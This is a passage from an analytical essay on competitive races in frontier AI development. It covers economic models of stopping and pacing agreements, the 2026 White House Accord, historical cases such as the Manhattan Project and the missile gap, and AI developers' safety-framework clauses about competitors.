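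When small advances in the technology have little value, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out if the laggard is far enough behind. When small advances are valuable and coming first matters a great deal, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to bargain. A laggard with a wide spread of prospects may be able to do this from further back, because the spread makes it as likely to win as a closer but more predictable laggard.

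*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers the extreme case of sharing, in which every lab publishes its findings about AI capabilities immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would have as much reason to slow down as if one rule bound them all. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and outsiders can add private research of their own to what they read. A bargain with one laggard likewise restrains no one else, and it may help an outsider if the shared knowledge leaks.

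### Agreeing to stop

Competitors can also agree to stop without exchanging anything. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms whose technology becomes more profitable and more dangerous as they develop it. Each firm can stop at any time but cannot start again. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they continue to profit from what they have built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at the point beyond which a firm would want to stop if its rival did. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further.

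This result can fail if a firm stops and its rival is slow to notice. In the meantime, the rival keeps getting ahead and adding to the danger. If the delay is long enough, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster strikes.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might be a type that never stops. In one of their examples, a race would cause a disaster after one year on average, if we measure time in years. A firm that stops while its rival carries on forever loses 37% of what it could expect from racing. Their formulas give the following outcomes when news of a stop takes two years to arrive on average:

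- If each firm thinks the chance that the other is willing to stop is below 9%, both always race.
- Between 9% and 17%, they may stop together or they may race forever.
- Above 17%, racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows. If each firm puts the chance at 50%, two firms that are both willing to stop race forever at most 4.4% of the time.

These thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in the example.

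Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can keep both firms from stopping. Instead of stopping on an agreed date, a firm can continue until it confirms that its rival has stopped, and this is more attractive when confirmation comes quickly. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news takes three years on average, they can still stop together. If it takes one year, both would prefer to wait for confirmation, so neither stops. If it takes six months, stopping becomes possible again, because a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow soon.

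An unknown outsider is much like the firm that never stops, since nobody can see what it is doing and it may not know that the others have stopped. But in this model the danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so an outsider that is behind adds no danger until it passes the point where the others stopped. If it is four years behind and makes steady progress, the agreement provides four safe years. If it might catch up with a single discovery, the safe period could end much sooner, and firms that cannot restart would have no way to respond.

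Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could restart, the threat of a new race could lead them to stop earlier, but it could also keep races going that would otherwise have ended.

### Agreeing on a pace

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms slow down and speed up as they like. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster becomes possible only when the most advanced firm's capabilities go beyond what safety research can handle. Pacing means both firms advance at the speed of safety research.

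A firm that breaks the agreement gains an advantage over its rival but puts both at risk of disaster, so pacing is easier to sustain when the technology is more dangerous. At intermediate levels of danger, firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

Secrecy matters most at these intermediate levels. If a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, it can race and build a lead before its rival reacts. The table applies the paper's formula to an invented example. Safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and firms discount the future at 25% a year. Development at full speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 50% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 30%.

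| Disasters per year when capabilities are ahead of safety | Longest delay at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.10 | Pacing never holds |
| 0.12 | 11 months |
| 0.15 | 2.4 years |
| 0.20 | 5.9 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any delay |

A short enough delay makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both firms racing is always an equilibrium in the model with hidden work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by admitting embedded evaluators, such as staff from the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), who can see a model before the firm deploys it. The money a leader might spend on investigating its rival could therefore also go toward letting the rival see the leader's work.

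Embedded evaluators cannot watch a laboratory that nobody knows about. Suppose two firms agree to work at half their top speed, while an outsider who is two years of full-speed work behind them races. The outsider catches up after four years. This need not end the agreement, because in the version of the model without hidden work, a leader may slow down to let a follower catch up, and both then keep the pace. The danger comes if the outsider keeps racing after it catches up.

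An agreement could let its members speed up when an outsider gets close, much as some AI developers' safety rules allow for competitors. Such a clause should require evidence about a particular outsider's progress. Nobody can rule out an unknown rival, so if the possibility of one were enough, members could use the clause whenever they liked. The evidence should also suggest that the outsider is close enough for a little extra speed to matter.

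### Outsiders and the White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

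*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that the Accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. It concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speed as before. The analysis describes no terms for companies that did not sign, and its model leaves out foreign rivals. Unlike the pacing agreements above, the Accord does not commit its members to slow down, so an outsider gives them no new reason to break it. However, the Accord also does little to reduce the danger from racing.

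The same model gives an idea of how an outsider would affect a stronger agreement. Three labs race through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are illustrative assumptions, not forecasts. If a rule held all three labs to the best common pace, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. If only one lab slowed to that pace, the chance would fall from 75% to 57%, because the other two would slow down only a little.

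Suppose that two labs follow the rule and an equally capable third races as before. The chance of catastrophe in the model is then about 39%, so the partial agreement achieves half the reduction in risk that a full one would. But the outsider finishes 51 months before the members and wins the commercial prize 96% of the time. People who care only about avoiding a catastrophe should want the two labs to follow the rule even without the third, but the labs themselves have a strong reason to refuse until it joins.

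Outsiders are more likely to join if they know what the rules are. The US government had already discussed a separate voluntary framework with large AI companies in August 2026. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. A small lab cannot follow rules it has not seen, so the large companies learn less about its intentions when it fails to comply.

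## Evidence from real races

Leaders hurry both when they know little about a rival and when they believe a rival is close. In the two best-known cases, the race for the atomic bomb and the missile gap, American officials knew little about their rival and also badly overestimated it. That makes it hard to tell how much of their haste came from uncertainty.

### The German bomb

In January 1939, physicists meeting in Washington heard that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the danger later that year. Some of the reasons for worry, according to HistoryNet, were that German scientists had begun work on uranium two years before the Americans and had quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, an ingredient for one kind of reactor. Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate, was working on the German side.

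According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States had little reliable intelligence on this work until late in the war. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes the attempts to get some. In 1942, American scientists improvised a network from their European contacts, but it found almost nothing useful. In the summer of 1943, the government put Brigadier General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, in charge of all atomic intelligence.

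By then the Germans had largely given up. Their work had foundered by the middle of 1942, and by the end of that year they had decided that a bomb project would probably fail, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued their research but never built a large industrial programme. The Americans learned this in November 1944, when Groves's Alsos mission followed the army into Strasbourg and found German physicists' papers at the university. The Manhattan Project had raced for about two years against a rival that was no longer trying to build a bomb.

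Preston (2017) attributes the Allied effort to uncertainty "coupled with fear of a worst case scenario." But Houghton writes that the Americans believed the German project was significantly ahead of theirs, so they didn't see Germany as a rival that would probably lose.

With full enmity and a combined spread of 10, a competitor 10 points ahead will accept up to 2.9 points of risk per unit of speed, while one that thinks it is 10 points behind will accept up to 15.3. No amount of spread could raise the first figure much above 2.9. So if the Americans were willing to take large risks because of Germany, most of that willingness must have come from their mistake about the average.

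Uncertainty still mattered, because it kept the mistake alive. Better intelligence in 1942 or 1943 could have corrected it.

After the war, the Americans made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. They dismantled much of their atomic intelligence organisation, and Houghton reports that the estimates of the following years rested mainly on speculation. The consensus was that the Soviet Union would have a bomb in 1953 at the earliest, but it tested one in 1949. The Americans knew very little about either programme, yet they feared the German one and assumed that they had years, perhaps decades, to prepare for the Soviet one. Ignorance alone can't explain both reactions. The Americans had great faith in German scientists, and they seem to have relied on that faith in place of knowledge.

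### Igniting the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project also faced a possible disaster of its own making. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Edward Teller suggested at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942 that a fission bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

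Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the probability of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere was very low. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory, and they agreed that they needed more experiments to be sure. Common Dreams quotes Compton's recollection that if the risk proved real, nobody must ever make the bombs. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton added that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

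This is a very low enmity on the scale used here, even though the two countries were at war. Suppose a German victory would have been one hundredth as bad as the end of life on Earth, and that waiting for the experiments would have raised the chance of a German victory by one percentage point. Waiting would then have been worthwhile if it removed an ignition risk of more than 1 in 10,000.

The project exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945, before anyone had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists relied on calculation. Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a secret report the following year. Their "safety factor" was the ratio of the rate at which the hot gas would radiate energy away to the rate at which fusion would produce it. Even though they based the chance of fusion on the full size of the nuclei, corrected for the electrical repulsion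 between them, they found that the gas would always lose energy faster than fusion produced it.

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to make the missing measurements, which showed that fusion was even less likely than Teller's group had assumed. The physicists had therefore kept a wide margin, but they learned how wide only after the test.

Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Teller privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests, and that uncertainty about German progress helps explain why the project went ahead anyway. That is plausible for 1942 and 1943, but not for the test itself in July 1945. By then, the Strasbourg papers were eight months old and Germany had surrendered. The United States still had reasons to hurry, because it was at war with Japan and President Truman was due to meet Stalin at Potsdam the day after the test,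 but neither Japan nor the Soviet Union was about to finish a bomb.

The news from Strasbourg changed very little. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because Germany was no longer a threat, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

The safety margin also did not recover after the German threat had gone. The Trinity bomb had the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT, and later hydrogen bombs were about a thousand times as powerful. Wiescher and Langanke report that larger bombs and underwater tests both reduced the estimated margin. Fear of Germany had helped start the project, but work continued for other purposes after that fear had gone.

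### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States, but they disagreed about how many. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records what each part of the government had expected a year earlier.

| Source of the estimate | Soviet ICBMs, mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs, mid-1963 |
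|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

In 1961 the United States had about 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. According to Weapons and Warfare, the four were R-7s at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, and the Soviet Union never deployed any others there. Khrushchev later called the R-7 merely a "symbolic counterthreat."

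The estimates for 1961 varied widely, but the bigger problem was that even the lowest was more than twelve times too high. The number of missiles can't be negative, so if officials had correctly expected four on average, the chance of 40 or more could have been at most 4/40, or 10%, however uncertain they were. Uncertainty alone therefore could not have made a Soviet lead likely. All three estimates implied a lead because they were centred far too high.

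Some officials had seen signs of this early. In April 1960, a group drawn from several intelligence agencies reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational Soviet ICBM site. The official estimate at the time projected 35 missiles on launchers by mid-year.

Much better evidence came in the summer of 1961 from Corona satellite photographs and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West. According to Weapons and Warfare, it conflicted so sharply with earlier expectations that the estimates did not change at once. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published, corrected them that September. American analysts put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers. They thought Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait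 for a better design.

Finding no missiles was informative only because the analysts now knew where they had looked. They judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where Soviet ICBMs were most likely to be. The head of Air Force intelligence still disagreed and believed that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers.

The Air Force, which operated America's bombers and ICBMs, had consistently given the highest estimates. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares today's AI lobbying with past cases in which groups that had special access to information and an interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. Wide uncertainty makes such exaggeration easier because nobody can refute a high estimate. A wide spread and a mistaken average are separate errors, but a wide spread can make a mistaken average harder to correct.

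The United States did not slow its missile programme after the correction, and by 1967 it had more than 1,000 ICBMs. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), analysts reported no evidence that the Soviet Union was trying even to match American numbers. The Soviet force did grow, and a later estimate, also published by the Office of the Historian, gives 205 to 235 launchers for mid-1964. Analysts in September 1961 already believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable, so the Soviet Union might have built them even without the American buildup.

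The missile gap is better evidence about speed than about safety. A country can build more missiles without handling each one less carefully, and the estimates don't show whether the Air Force dropped any precautions in order to deploy its own missiles sooner.

### Rushed proteins

Historical races are few, and each has many possible causes, but biology has thousands of small races with a measurable result. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied scientists who determine the three-dimensional structures of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data, and scientists can't manipulate those scores. It also records when each team collected its data and deposited its structure.

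Hill and Stein first predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only what was known about the protein beforehand. They call this prediction the structure's potential. In a sample of about 20,000 structures, they then compared those at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

High-potential structures were 3.8 percentage points more likely to have two teams working on them at once, up from about 6%. Teams finished them more than two months sooner, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

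Important proteins might be harder to solve. To check this, Hill and Stein used a group of federally funded researchers whose job was to cover many kinds of protein and who cared less about publishing first. These researchers spent more time on high-potential structures than on others, while other scientists spent less. Comparing the two groups removes the effect of any difficulty they shared. By this comparison, competition made teams finish high-potential structures more than four months (about 20%) sooner and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

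This is good evidence that competition makes people less careful, but not that uncertainty does. In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist doesn't know whether a rival exists or when it started, but believes that any rival started within some period before or after the scientist did, with every date equally likely. When that period is longer, there is more uncertainty, and both scientists take more time because a close finish is less likely.

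Suppose there is an even chance that a team has a rival, and that both would plan to work for the same length of time. If the rival could have started up to six months before or after the team, finishing a month sooner raises the team's chance of being first by 4.2 percentage points. If the rival could have started up to two years before or after, the gain is only 1.0 point. The archive can't be used to test this prediction because it doesn't record what each team believed about its rivals.

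In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that a rival was unlikely (less than a 10% chance) and others that a rival was very likely (more than 90%). Among the 309 who answered, the first group planned to spend 17 months on the project and the second group 11. The second group also planned less quality checking, but the difference was much smaller, at 3.4% on an index of six checks. It was 5% to 10% for the most substantial checks, such as repeating the main experiment. Researchers in other fields gave broadly similar answers.

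The survey holds uncertainty nearly constant. A person who thinks a rival is 10% likely is as unsure as one who thinks a rival is 90% likely, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is the same in both cases. The survey therefore shows how people respond to a more probable rival, and it would have needed a 50% condition to reveal more about the effect of uncertainty. About nine in ten of the scientists invited did not reply, and what people plan in a survey may differ from what they do in a laboratory.

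The stakes were also modest. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that losing one of these races reduced a team's citations by 21%. Later teams could repair poor work, and their improved structures eventually closed about three-quarters of the quality gap. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. A developer of a dangerous technology may lose much more by coming second and may not get a chance to repair its mistakes.

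### DeepSeek's surprise

In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that few people had ranked among the leading AI developers, released a reasoning model called R1. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests, and anyone could download it. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called DeepSeek's R1 impressive, welcomed the new competitor and said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly in line with the existing trend, and called for stricter controls on chip exports to China to slow Chinese competitors.

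It is harder to show that anyone gave up safety. OpenAI released a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, on January 31, but it had announced that timing in December. On February 2 it released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and it published the tool's safety report 23 days later. A safety report is a weaker precaution when it comes after the release than before. But the order of events doesn't show that DeepSeek was the cause, or that OpenAI did less testing.

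The surprise also makes R1 a poor test of how leaders respond to uncertainty. Before January 2025, the leading developers could have worried that an unknown company might suddenly advance, but there is little sign that this worry changed their plans. Once R1 appeared, they were responding to a known competitor that was close to them, and they knew roughly how good its model was.

### Rules about competitors

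Several developers have written rules for how a competitor's conduct could change their own safeguards. These rules differ in how much the developer must know about the competitor.

- **OpenAI's Preparedness Framework**, in the version of April 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.
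- **Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy**, in its 2024 and 2025 versions, set a lower bar. Anthropic might reduce its required safeguards if a competitor had passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent measures, or was about to.
- **Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework**, in the version of September 2025, is the vaguest. The company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The trigger is what competitors do about safety, and the framework sets no standard of evidence.

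A merely possible rival would not satisfy the OpenAI clause, and probably not the older Anthropic one, which requires a competitor that has crossed the threshold or soon will. Both clauses rest on the idea that if somebody else has already created a danger, one more developer with weaker safeguards adds little to it, whereas the argument for hurrying depends on extra speed helping the developer to win.

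Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to separate the precautions it would take regardless of what others did from those it recommended for the whole industry. It dropped an earlier promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. It would still delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

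This condition is more sensitive to an unseen rival. A company can compare its models with those its competitors have released, but it can't rule out a better one that somebody has kept secret. That possibility would release Anthropic from the commitment if it had to be certain of its lead, but not if it only had to think it was probably ahead.

In its 2018 charter, by contrast, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Under the charter, a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

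That trigger requires a project to be likely to succeed, so it would rarely apply to a dark horse. It also applies to each project separately. If ten independent projects each have a 10% chance of succeeding within two years, the chance that at least one does is 65%, but none comes near the threshold. The commitment also covers only projects that OpenAI trusts, which are the ones it has least reason to race against.

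### Racing without a race

Some writers doubt that AI developers are in a race, however fast they are moving. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace separates what people are doing from what is in their interest. Companies can compete to build AI quickly even if going fast is a mistake for each of them, just as chess champions can play each other aggressively even if all the prizes are for checkers.

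Grace imagines rival cities, each dragging a large wooden horse through its gates. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Other cities pulling in horses does not make it wise for a city to do the same.

This is a claim about payoffs, that each unit of speed may add more danger than a leader should accept against any rival. A developer that thinks its systems are fairly safe will reply that, by its own estimate, going fast is worth the risk. Grace and that developer could agree completely about the rivals and still disagree about speed, because they disagree about how dangerous the systems are.

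It matters which of them is right because people use the importance of winning to justify imposing large risks on others. They also use it to dismiss agreements to slow down, assuming that a rival with so much to gain will never stop.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises a different doubt, about whether the other side is racing. In public, China does not obviously talk or act as if it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race are largely missing, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. But if Americans keep describing a race, China may feel it has to join one.

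Public behaviour is weak evidence about secret plans, as the Manhattan Project shows. A country can also produce a strong competitor without a national effort to reach superintelligence. DeepSeek says it aims to build artificial general intelligence, and American developers would have to compete with it whether or not the Chinese government shared that goal.
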